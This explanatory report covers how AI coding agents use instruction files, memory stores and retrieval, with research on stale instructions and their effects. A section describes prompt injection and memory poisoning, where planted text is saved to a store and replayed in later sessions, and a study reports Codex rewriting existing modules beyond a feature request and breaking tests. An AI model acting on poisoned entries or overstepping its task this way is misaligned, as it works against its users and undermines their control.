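# Knowledge Stores for AI Coding Agents: Shared Memory, Documentation and Retrieval, and How Far They Can Be Trusted

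## Where coding agents keep lasting knowledge and how it reaches the model

A coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and running code. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing login test", and the agent searches the project, opens files, edits them and runs the tests until they pass. By default, the agent starts each job without any information from the last one, so developers and vendors keep lasting knowledge outside the model, in files, databases and documentation services, and give the agent parts of it when the next job begins. A knowledge store is any collection of text or data that outlasts a job and that later jobs can read. An entry is one item in a store, such as a line in a file or a record in a database.

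A knowledge store saves people from repeatedly explaining things like the build command to a coding agent. However, the agent may act on an entry that is outdated, that was wrong when the agent wrote it, or that an attacker planted.

### Why nothing carries over by itself

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent follows. The software combines the developer's request with some surrounding text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from a developer can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

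The software around the model is called the harness. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines the harness as the layer of tools, memory, permission limits and feedback that turns a stateless model into a working agent. A stateless model retains nothing between requests, so Codex sends the whole conversation again each time. The programming interface has an option that would avoid this, but Bolin explains that OpenAI leaves it off, partly because some customers do not allow their data to be retained.

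The context is all the text that a model receives when it produces its next output. Anthropic defines it as a set of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A model can read only so many tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. A session is one run of an agent, from an empty context to the end of its task. Claude Code writes each session's transcript to disk, and a user can reopen an old session and continue it. But a new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If an agent learns something about a flaky test on Monday, the finding is in a log file that the agent has no reason to open in a new session on Tuesday. Duke University's guide for analysts, *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations*, warns that Codex can seem to remember a whole project when each response comes only from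 the context that the application supplies.

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the conversation. After this step, called compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so the rules in that file survive even if the summary omits them.

### Five kinds of store

| Kind of store | Who writes it | Location | When it enters the context | Who can change it |
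|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | Developers, sometimes from the agent's draft | The repository, the user's home folder, or a path that the employer manages | At the start of a session; for some subfolders, when the agent works there | Anyone who can commit to the repository; the user; the administrator |
| Memory files (MEMORY.md) | The agent | The user's machine | An index or summary at the start, details on demand | The agent, the user, and any program with access to the user's files |
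| Databases of past work (Copilot Memory, Mem0) | The agent, or software that extracts entries from its sessions | The vendor's cloud or a local database | At the start of a session, or when a search finds a match | Users whose sessions produce entries; administrators |
| Documentation about the codebase (folder maps, wikis) | Developers or agents | The repository or a wiki | When the agent opens or searches it | Anyone with editing rights; any software that regenerates the pages |
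| Outside documentation services (Context7) | Library maintainers and the service's operator | The operator's servers | When the agent calls the service's tool | The operator and its contributors |

Instruction files are the simplest of these. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex assembles them at the start of each run. It takes one file from the user's home folder, then at most one from each folder on the path from the project root down to the current folder, and joins them in that order until the total reaches 32 KiB. Guidance from a nearer folder "overrides" earlier guidance only by coming later in the prompt, and both versions are in the context. (If a folder has an AGENTS.override.md, however, Codex reads it instead of the AGENTS.md beside it.) Claude Code joins its CLAUDE.md files in the same order, and Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict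 each other, Claude may follow either. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, so one committed file can now instruct agents from competing vendors.

The agent writes memory files itself, and no one reviews them before it next reads them. In Claude Code, this memory is on by default for sessions on the user's own machine, with a separate folder for each repository. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index file, MEMORY.md, into every session, and the agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions about the project, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* now says that the agent skips whatever it can derive from the code, including architecture and file paths. An earlier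 edition of the page listed architecture notes and build commands among the things the agent saved. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, but it should result in fewer notes that ordinary code edits can make false.

Codex has a memory feature, off by default, that works in the background to turn earlier sessions into local files (OpenAI, *Memories*). According to Vaughan's practitioner account, *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), once a session has been idle for six hours, a small model summarises it into a database, provided the session is no more than 30 days old. When enough summaries have accumulated, another model run merges them into a MEMORY.md and a shorter summary file. The harness inserts the shorter file into later sessions, so what those sessions read has been summarised twice.

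Databases of past work differ from memory files mainly in how widely they are shared. *Agent memory*, a survey of designs from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, gives the example of Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and can share them across an organisation. GitHub's Copilot Memory keeps facts about a repository in the cloud and checks them against the code before use. A session run by anyone with write access can add a fact, which is then used for every Copilot Memory user with access to that repository. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, facts are recalled when a session starts, so a developer can receive a colleague's entry without asking for it.

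Documentation about a codebase can be as simple as a list of its folders. For projects with an unhelpful folder structure, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) recommends a short file at the root that describes each top-level folder in one line. Some teams also have a read-only agent study a subsystem and write up its findings before another agent edits anything.

Outside documentation services cover other people's code, typically the libraries a project depends on. The agent reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to external data and services. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* uses one such service, Context7, as its sample MCP server. The project's team does not control what these services return.

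### Retrieval by similarity

A harness can load a short file whole, but not ten thousand notes or a million lines of code, so large stores need a search step that picks out a few entries for the task. The most common method beyond plain keyword search uses embeddings. GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing* describes how software first breaks the material into chunks, such as single functions, and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. At search time, according to the GitLab design document *Semantic Code Search* (partiaga, 2026), the software also converts the question into a vector and returns the stored vectors nearest to it.

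"Nearest" needs a measure, and a usual one, which Morph, a seller of code-search tools, describes for its field, is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and an entry vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here |q| is the length of the vector q, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it.

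Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a tidy label. For a small example, suppose there are two, the first for how much a text concerns testing and the second for how much it concerns build tools. A developer asks, "How do I build and test this project?", and the question becomes (4, 3). The store holds two notes:

- The old note, two years old: "To build and test the project, run make test." Its vector is (3, 4).
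- The current note, from last month: "We removed the Makefile in the move to Bazel. Bazel now handles compiling, caching and packaging, and also runs the tests." Its vector is (5, 12), because most of it concerns build tools.

The question and the old note both have length 5, and the current note has length 13. The scores are:

- old note: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- current note: (4×5 + 3×12) / (5×13) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86

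The old note scores higher, so a system that returns only the best match gives the agent a command that no longer works. The formula doesn't account for a note's age or accuracy, so the old note's score stayed at 0.96 even after the team deleted the Makefile and the note became false. If anything, the method favours the old note here, because its wording is close to the question, while the current note is mostly about the migration.

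Stored dates, version numbers and status labels can help because the system can filter on them before it ranks entries. AAIF recommends this but cautions that the newest entry is not always the most authoritative. For example, a speculative note from yesterday should not displace a decision that the team approved last year. If the system instead returns both the old and new entries, the model has to infer that one replaced the other. AAIF cites the STALE benchmark, which tests models on 400 scenarios where later evidence invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it outright. The best model in that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has since been superseded, scored 55.2 percent. Models sometimes identified a fact as out of date but still failed to apply the change in their next actions.

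### Searching the live code

An agent can also skip the stored index and search the files as they stand. Claude Code does this with grep, a program that finds exact text patterns, and then opens the files that match. Anthropic argues that embedding indexes fall behind in busy projects, so that a search may return a function that the team renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that it is gone. A search of the live code cannot return a stale summary, because there is no summary. (It can still turn up an outdated comment.)

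Anthropic sells a tool that works this way, and the companies that build indexes disagree with it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, compares fingerprints of files to find the ones that have changed, then splits those into chunks and re-embeds them in the background. In Cursor's *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain report that the company's agent does significantly better when it can search by meaning as well as with grep, and The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds* gives the company's figure of a 12.5 percent improvement in answer accuracy. Both sides are describing their own products. Still, Cursor's method seems to answer much of the complaint, at least for code, because the index can be rebuilt from the code itself and any errors should last only until that happens.

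Re-embedding an index of notes does not correct the outdated ones. The software can re-embed the note about `make test` every night and will get (3, 4) every time, because its text has not changed. A person or process has to compare the note with the project and rewrite it.

Live search also has drawbacks. The agent has to repeat it in every session, and the files it opens take up context. Anthropic says that a search for a vague pattern across a billion lines would fill the context window before the work began, and that live search works best when the agent already has some idea where to look. Providing that idea is one purpose of the agent's instruction files. Grep also can't find what nobody wrote into the code, such as why the team dropped a library. Most harnesses combine the two approaches by loading a little stored text at the start and searching live from there.

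### Where text enters and how much it counts

Once an entry is in the context, the weight a model gives it depends partly on the type of message it arrives in. Developers train models to obey system messages, which come from the vendor or operator, and user messages ahead of text that tools return. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. In the interface that Codex uses, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output is not on that list. The harness appends it during the work as a separate type of item, and the model should treat it as information about the world, even if it contains commands.

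The harness determines how much authority a store has by choosing where to insert its text. Codex describes file and network permissions in a developer message, then adds the user's standing instructions with the user role. InfoQ (2026) reports that AGENTS.md goes in this part of the prompt. Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that this gives "no guarantee of strict compliance". According to Anthropic's glossary, the harness sends the same material to some models as a separate message with the system role, so a file's rank can vary even within one product. For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic points users to permission settings and to hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set moments regardless of the model's output.

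An instruction such as "Install packages with pnpm, not npm" can carry different authority depending on where it is stored. In AGENTS.md, it reaches the model with the user role, and the agent should comply. In a README that the agent opens, or an answer from a documentation service, it arrives as tool output, and the agent may treat it as a fact about how some project works. In a Codex memory, it arrives in the summary file, which OpenAI inserts into the system prompt, according to Vaughan. If that is literally right, a sentence produced by two summarising models outranks the one that the team reviewed and committed. The blog's wording may be imprecise, since OpenAI confirms only that Codex injects memories into later sessions. OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or in version-controlled documentation.

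Storing a text can also give it more authority without anyone deciding that it should. A web page that an agent reads is tool output. If the agent writes a note based on that page into its memory file, the harness loads the note at the start of the next session alongside the user's own instructions, and the wording may not show that the content came from a stranger. AAIF holds that neither a source nor a note drawn from it should gain the authority of an approved instruction just because it was stored. Codex has a related setting that excludes sessions that used web search or MCP tools from memory generation. With this setting on, Codex keeps no memories from those sessions, even of the parts that had nothing to do with the web.

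Prompt injection makes this a security matter. It occurs when an agent reads text in a file, web page or tool result and treats it as an instruction against its user's wishes. The instruction hierarchy is one defence, but models learn it through training and can fail to follow it. Vendors add other defences, such as requiring approval for risky commands. An injection that works only through a web page affects a new session only if the agent reads the page and follows the injection again. If the injection leads to an entry in a store, the harness repeats it in later sessions. Putting entries into a store to influence later sessions in this way is called memory poisoning.

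### Stale, wrong from the start, or planted

When GitHub (2026) described the design of Copilot's memory, it said its biggest concern was "outdated, incorrect, or even maliciously injected memories". A check that catches one of these faults can miss another.

A stale entry, such as the note about make test, was correct when its author wrote it but became false when the code or the world changed. The change can happen outside the repository, as in Anthropic's example of a rule that tells the agent to split every refactoring into single-file changes. The rule helped an earlier model stay on track but would stop a newer one from making coordinated edits that it handles well. Comparing the rule with the code would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic suggests reviewing files that contain such rules every three to six months.

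Other entries are wrong from the start. An agent may misread a function or generalise from a single case. AAIF points out that a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a lasting preference for it. An agent may also record a convention from a branch that the team later abandons, so the entry was never true of the main code. Dates do not reveal these errors, because the newest entry may be the mistaken one. Checking an entry against its evidence helps, provided the entry says what that evidence is.

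A planted entry is one that an attacker put in the store or caused an agent to write there. It can be recent and well phrased, and it won't contradict the code if it concerns something the code can't confirm, such as which outside package the team prefers. To catch it, a reviewer needs to know its provenance, meaning who wrote it and what material it came from. The version history of a committed AGENTS.md supplies part of that record, but a memory file in a home folder has no such history unless the user creates one. Claude Code stamps many of its notes with the time of the last write, which helps a reader judge their age but doesn't identify the web page, file or conversation they came from.

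## Instruction files in repositories: accuracy, upkeep and effect on results

Developers commit AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md alongside their code, so in a public repository anyone can read the files, see how they changed and compare them with the code they describe. That makes them easier to study than memory files on a user's machine. In 2026, several research groups measured how well projects maintain these files and whether agents do better work with them.

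### What the files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and a code change in the previous 90 days. Of these, 26.3 percent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the root folder, as did 59.6 percent of the 89 with the most stars. When a repository has both files, one usually just points to the other, so Zarzycki treats the pair as a single "instruction set".

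The median set has 818 words. On average, 52.6 percent of a set's statements are rules, 29.8 percent describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) includes a short sample file. It lists the commands for installing dependencies, starting the development server and running the tests, followed by an instruction to use TypeScript's strict mode and advice to run single tests rather than the whole suite.

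Rules about code conventions appear in 74.4 percent of Zarzycki's sets and rules about building the project in 72.6 percent. About half the sets tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Some rules seem to respond to bad habits in agents. For example, 4.9 percent of the files with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass. Projects disagree about whether an agent should disclose its involvement. Rules on commit messages more often forbid crediting the AI than require it, while rules on pull requests (proposed changes that others review before merging) more often require disclosure. These topic figures are approximate because language models assigned the topics, and a human reviewer agreed with their choice of subject area only 43 to 50 percent of the time.

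Of the rules and other directives, 74.0 percent come without a stated reason. Without one, a developer who wonders whether an old rule still applies has nothing to check it against. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that CLAUDE.md files tend to accumulate instructions over time, and that recording the reason for an instruction makes it easier to remove later.

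Two full instruction files in one repository can lead agents to behave differently. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in different files of the same repository. In 62 pairs, or 16.1 percent, an agent would behave differently depending on which file it read. In Dawarich, an open-source app for tracking location history, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md specifies Biome. A developer who uses Codex and a colleague who uses Claude Code could therefore format the same file differently. Not every difference is a mistake, though. Half of the 386 pairs concerned different folders or components, and Shanto and colleagues found no pair in which it was impossible to follow both sections.

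### Generated files and common faults

Many harnesses can draft the first version of an instruction file. The user types a command, usually `/init`, and the agent inspects the repository and writes the file. The prompt that Codex uses for this is public, and dos Santos and colleagues describe it as an instruction to summarize the project's structure, build and test commands, coding style and pull request requirements.

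It is hard to know how many files began this way. Claude Code's command leaves a recognisable opening line, which Zarzycki found in 11.5 percent of instruction sets, and Codex's leaves a typical set of headings, but other tools leave no signature. Counting those signatures, other traces in the text and first commits that carry an AI agent's mark, a third of the sets show some sign of a generator, a tool, shared text or an AI agent's help. In 93 sets, a framework or tool had written a block into the file. The web framework Next.js, for example, inserts a warning that its programming interface may differ from the model's training data. (Malicious software with access to the file can add text in the same way.)

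Generated files often repeat things the agent could find for itself, and dos Santos and colleagues include this kind of fault in a catalogue of six "configuration smells". A smell, in software engineering, is a sign of a likely problem rather than a proven defect. They collected the six from 14 articles and documentation pages, then looked for them in 100 files from popular open-source applications:

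| Smell | Meaning | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that an automatic checker already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks, loaded in every session | 29 |
| Init fossilization | No change since the file's first commit | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Rules that contradict each other | 16 |
| Blind reference | A link to another document without a word on its purpose | 14 |

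For the four smells that a language model detected, the table includes only the cases that a manual check confirmed. The model also reported 12 conflicts that were false positives. In one real conflict, a project called Inkline gave two different folders for new interface components. The longest file, for a JavaScript obfuscator, had 1,477 lines, including a list of the product's features.

Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one smell, but dos Santos and colleagues didn't measure whether agents do worse with a file that has smells. The catalogue records what practitioners advise against. The rule for init fossilization is especially crude, because a short file that was right on its first day may need no edits.

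### How often anyone edits the files

Published figures for upkeep seem to contradict each other, mostly because each group counted different things in different places. Zarzycki reports that developers edited 81.8 percent of instruction sets after creating them. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, report that teams commit 73.8 percent of their AI configuration once and never modify it. Shanto and colleagues report that 40.4 percent of files had only one recorded modification.

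Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Only 217 had any AI configuration that passed their checks, and they reconstructed the histories of 196. Their figure of 73.8 percent covers every kind of configuration that a team commits for its AI tools, including instruction files, settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents. A settings file may need no changes for a year. They also dropped repositories with only one candidate file, which would exclude a project whose whole setup was a single AGENTS.md. The figure therefore can't show how often companies edit AGENTS.md itself, although *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites it as evidence that most instruction files are never updated.

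The 40.4 percent comes from a narrower record, a dataset of pull requests submitted by AI agents, in which Shanto and colleagues found modifications to 448 instruction files. The dataset omits edits that developers made by hand and committed directly, and the 448 files exclude any that no agent's pull request changed. The figure therefore describes how often agents' pull requests change a file, given that at least one did. Shanto and colleagues caution that a single recorded event doesn't mean the file stayed unchanged.

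Zarzycki's sample is biased the other way, toward more edits, because it contains only popular projects with recent activity and an edit to either AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md counts as an edit to the set. Counted separately, 80.0 percent of AGENTS.md files and 67.7 percent of CLAUDE.md files have more than one commit. The CLAUDE.md figure may be lower partly because many of those files only point to AGENTS.md and have little to update.

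*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports a figure between the extremes for a broader group of open-source projects.

| Study | Unit | Repositories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set | Open source, at least 1,000 stars, active | 18.2% never edited |
| dos Santos and colleagues | Single file | 100 of the most-starred open-source applications with such a file | 24% never edited |
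| Ghimire and Damian | Single file | 3,346 open-source projects, median 530 stars | 38% never edited |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Any committed AI configuration | Private, from 27 companies | 73.8% never edited |
| Shanto and colleagues | Single file with an edit in an agent's pull request | 283 open-source repositories | 40.4% with one recorded modification |

Between a fifth and two fifths of instruction files in open source have not changed since the day they were added. An older study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, which Zarzycki cites, put the share at half. Samples of more popular projects show more upkeep, but the age of the files probably matters too. Ghimire and Damian collected their projects in early 2026 and observed each file for a median of only 67 days, whereas Zarzycki counted edits until October.

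Edits to instruction files mostly add text. The pull requests that Shanto and colleagues examined added headings about building and running the project 959 times and removed them 239 times, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 of the study's categories. Even busy projects can be slow to correct outdated instructions. Xu and Wu found that after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an agent instruction file described it as a React 18 project for another 13 days. In the repository of Codex itself, for 24 days an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

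### How well the files match the code

How recently a file was edited doesn't show whether it is accurate. To test accuracy directly, Ghimire and Damian picked out two kinds of statement that a program can check. A path claim mentions a folder or file in the repository, as in "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A dependency rule restricts which parts of the code may import other parts or an outside library, for example by forbidding client code to import anything from the server folder.

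They found 41,090 path claims in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. A script looked for each path in the repository and couldn't find 2,182 of them, or 5.3 percent. Many of these were not mistakes, because the script had also collected placeholders, example paths and folders that exist only after a build. Ghimire checked a sample of 180 missing paths by hand and judged 42 percent to be real errors, which gives an estimate for all the claims:

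5.3% × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%

For README files in the same projects, the script failed to find 12.2 percent of the paths, but only 29 percent of the sampled failures were real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.5 percent. Ghimire and Damian regard READMEs and instruction files as about equally accurate, since the gap narrows when they compare only projects where both contain path claims. The READMEs contained only 1,857 path claims in total, so developers evidently describe a project's layout far more for agents than for people.

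About 56 percent of the real errors were there from the start, and the other 44 percent were statements that had gone stale. Of the original errors, some named a file that the team had already renamed, some described a planned folder that nobody built, and a few named files that seemed to be invented. A tool that only looks for drift would miss the original errors.

Ghimire and Damian also replayed each file's history to see what happened to the 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, following each for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 1,151 claims (2.6 percent) went stale because the path disappeared. Developers, or their agents, removed or corrected 706 of these (61 percent), mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The 445 left unrepaired had been out of date for a median of 59 days. A stale path is therefore usually either corrected immediately or left alone, and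 the repair rate is weak evidence of how accurate a neglected file will be after a year.

The dependency rules did worse. After filtering and review, Ghimire and Damian had 184 rules from 115 projects that they could check automatically. The code already violated 33 of them (18 percent) on the day they were written. This is probably an undercount, because Ghimire reviewed by hand 40 rules that the checker had passed and found missed violations in 5. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file, so these violations did not come from later changes to the code.

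Whether such a rule is wrong depends on its purpose. One project banned a JSON library from its business code when 107 imports of it were in place, and all 107 were still there at the end of the study. The rule is false as a description of the code, but it may be what the team wants for new code. Another project banned a user interface library and stated that it was actively removing it, and imports fell from 132 to 74. Ghimire and Damian recommend the second project's approach, which is to state the goal in the file and say that the code hasn't reached it yet. Most of the files they read didn't mention such a gap, which leaves an agent with a rule in its instructions and many counterexamples in the code it opens. In Xu and Wu's experiments, when the instruction file and the code conflicted this way, agents mostly followed the file.

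New violations were rare. Of 7,480 later commits that touched code under one of the rules, human reviewers confirmed that 14 added a forbidden import. The rate was 2.9 per thousand for commits with a visible trace of an agent and 1.6 per thousand for other commits, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) report stale references in 23.0 percent of repositories. They ran a tool made for checking READMEs, unchanged, on 612 instruction files from 356 repositories. The tool extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, file, script or library, and flags a name if it was in the code when the instruction file first appeared but is now gone. It flagged 230 names in 82 repositories. In one case, the file still referred to a function called `runDAGs`, which the team had apparently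 renamed when it rewrote the interface.

The 230 flagged names are only 1.27 percent of the 18,048 that the tool could verify, so the two papers are less far apart than their headline numbers suggest. One counts claims and the other counts repositories with at least one bad reference. A rough calculation shows how a small error rate per claim can become a large share of projects. Ghimire and Damian's sample has 41,090 / 3,346 ≈ 12.3 path claims per project. If each has a 2.2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a project has at least one wrong claim is:

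1 − (1 − 0.022)^12.3 ≈ 0.24

That is close to 23.0 percent, but the match is only illustrative, because the two studies measure different things. Ghimire and Damian's rate covers folders and files, and includes claims that were never true. Treude and Baltes looked for code names of all kinds and counted only those that had gone stale. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since errors tend to cluster in neglected files. Among Ghimire and Damian's projects, 72 percent had no missing path. The share with a real error must be smaller than the remaining 28 percent, because more than half of the missing paths were false alarms.

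Treude and Baltes point out weaknesses in the 23.0 percent figure. When one of them inspected 50 flagged names, 32 were genuine and the rest were false alarms or unclear, which inflates the figure. The tool also misses some cases because it ignores references that developers added in later edits. They treat the number as evidence that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

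### Whether the files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files affect coding agents' results by running agents on the same tasks with and without them. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in popular Python projects, and built a new benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. Each agent attempted the new tasks once with no file, once with a file it had generated using its vendor's recommended command, and once with the developers' own file. The SWE-bench projects had no developer-written files, so agents attempted those tasks only with a generated file and with none. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two GPT-5 models, and Qwen Code with a small open model, all since superseded. An agent succeeded if its change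 passed every test.

With generated files, the average success rate fell by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench and 2 percent on the new tasks. With the developers' files, it rose by 2.4 percent. None of these changes is statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files is 0.21, so if the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in five. If the 2.4 percent is in percentage points, it is about 13 extra successes in 552 attempts (138 tasks with four agents). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Costs rose more clearly, by 20 and 23 percent with generated files and by up to 19 percent with the developers' files.

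Summaries of the paper by Gloaguen and colleagues differ because its conclusion changed. An earlier abstract stated that instruction files "generally reduce task success rates". InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* describes that earlier version and reports a 3 percent drop for generated files and a 4 percent gain for human-written ones. The latest version concludes that the files make no significant difference to success but raise the cost.

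Agents followed the files, so ignored instructions don't explain the extra cost. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. With a file present, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code, which was often sensible but unnecessary for the particular task. Repository overviews, which vendors recommend and most generated files contain, are mainly meant to help agents find the relevant code, but agents took about as many steps to reach the files that needed changing as they did without them. One of the smaller models spent extra steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the harness had already put it in the context.

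This result doesn't settle whether instruction files are useful in general, for two reasons. First, Python is so common in training data that the models may already know most of what a Python project's file would explain. Second, passing tests is a narrow measure. If a team's file requires one logging library and forbids another, an agent that obeys gives the team what it asked for, but the tests would probably pass either way. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for practices the agent couldn't guess. A developer quoted by InfoQ goes further and argues that the files are worth most in large private codebases, where they hold knowledge that the model can't infer. That is plausible, but the benchmark had no such codebases.

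In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite effect on cost. They ran agents on 124 pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 28.64 percent lower and agents produced 16.58 percent fewer output tokens, while task completion was comparable.

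The two papers' results on success are compatible, as neither found a clear change. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, point out that Lulla and colleagues measured cost rather than correctness, on focused pull requests. The two papers also use different measures of cost. Lulla and colleagues report running time and the text that the model writes, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues report the total cost, which includes the text the model reads. An instruction file adds to that text in every round of the agent's loop.

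Medians and averages can also move in opposite directions, because a file can save time on most tasks and still raise the average. For example, five tasks might each take 10 minutes without a file. With the file, four might take 8 minutes because the agent finds the right command at once, and the fifth might take 30 because the agent follows the file's instructions to run a long series of checks. The median would fall from 10 minutes to 8, while the average would rise to 12.4. Nobody has shown that this explains the results, and the two groups also used different repositories and files.

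Some effects may appear only after an agent's change has passed its tests. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Among projects that had not previously used AI tools built into a code editor, cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53 percent in those without committed AI configuration files and by 27 percent in those with them. Warnings from automatic code checkers also rose about 1.7 times as much in projects without the files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that teams that write such files may simply be more careful in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the files improved the code. The comparison does, however, measure a kind of quality that Gloaguen's tests weren't designed to detect.

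How a file is produced also seems to matter. Shepard and Albrecht test the agent's guidance on many synthetic tasks and revise it based on the results, rather than accepting the first draft. They keep the harness the same so that only the guidance varies. They report that guidance refined this way helps, but a file generated in a single pass does not. This fits with Gloaguen and colleagues' poor results for generated files, all of which were first drafts.

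It is less clear which lines in an instruction file improve results. Ghimire and Damian cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code. But Zarzycki reports that in the same research, random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones.

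## How agents act on an out-of-date instruction file

Many projects have at least one wrong line in their instruction files. In 2026, three research groups tested whether agents act on such lines. Two groups wrote files that contradicted the code's conventions, such as how a program reports its progress. The third used real lines that named a file or folder the project had since moved. Agents mostly followed the wrong conventions, which made their new code worse. When given outdated paths, they usually lost a little time but still finished the job.

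### Conventions that the code has abandoned

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file conflicted with the existing code. For example, CLAUDE.md might still say "Use print() for progress messages" after a team has switched every module to the `logging` library. Each project had three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Writing the feature meant choosing four or five times between the convention the file required and the one the existing code consistently used.

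There were 16 kinds of choice, including logging, import statements and the handling of money. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, some projects had a file that required `print` and code that used `logging`, and others had a file that required `logging` and code that used `print`. A model's general preference for `logging` therefore couldn't explain the results. The feature requests did not mention conventions.

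Xu and Wu ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. They also tested a remedy, a single sentence in the user's own instruction file, which the harness loads in every project. In total there were 40 × 2 agents × 2 conditions × 2 repeats = 320 runs. A script classified each choice in the new code, and a separate model, which was not told the condition, checked whether the agents' final replies mentioned a conflict.

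Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent) matched the outdated file and 4.2 percent matched the code. The rest matched neither.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, but 86.2 percent of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", blaming the code rather than the file. A developer who reads such a reply learns about the mismatch but still has to rework the new code.

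Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. Although the user had asked only for a feature, in 20 runs Codex also rewrote existing modules to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20. In a project called kanbanlite, Codex replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain text constants, and the original tests could no longer import it. The rewritten programs may still have worked on their own, since even a consistent rewrite fails tests written for the old interface, but any other code that used that interface would fail too.

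The remedy is to tell the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflict, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, without the sentence | Codex, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
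| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
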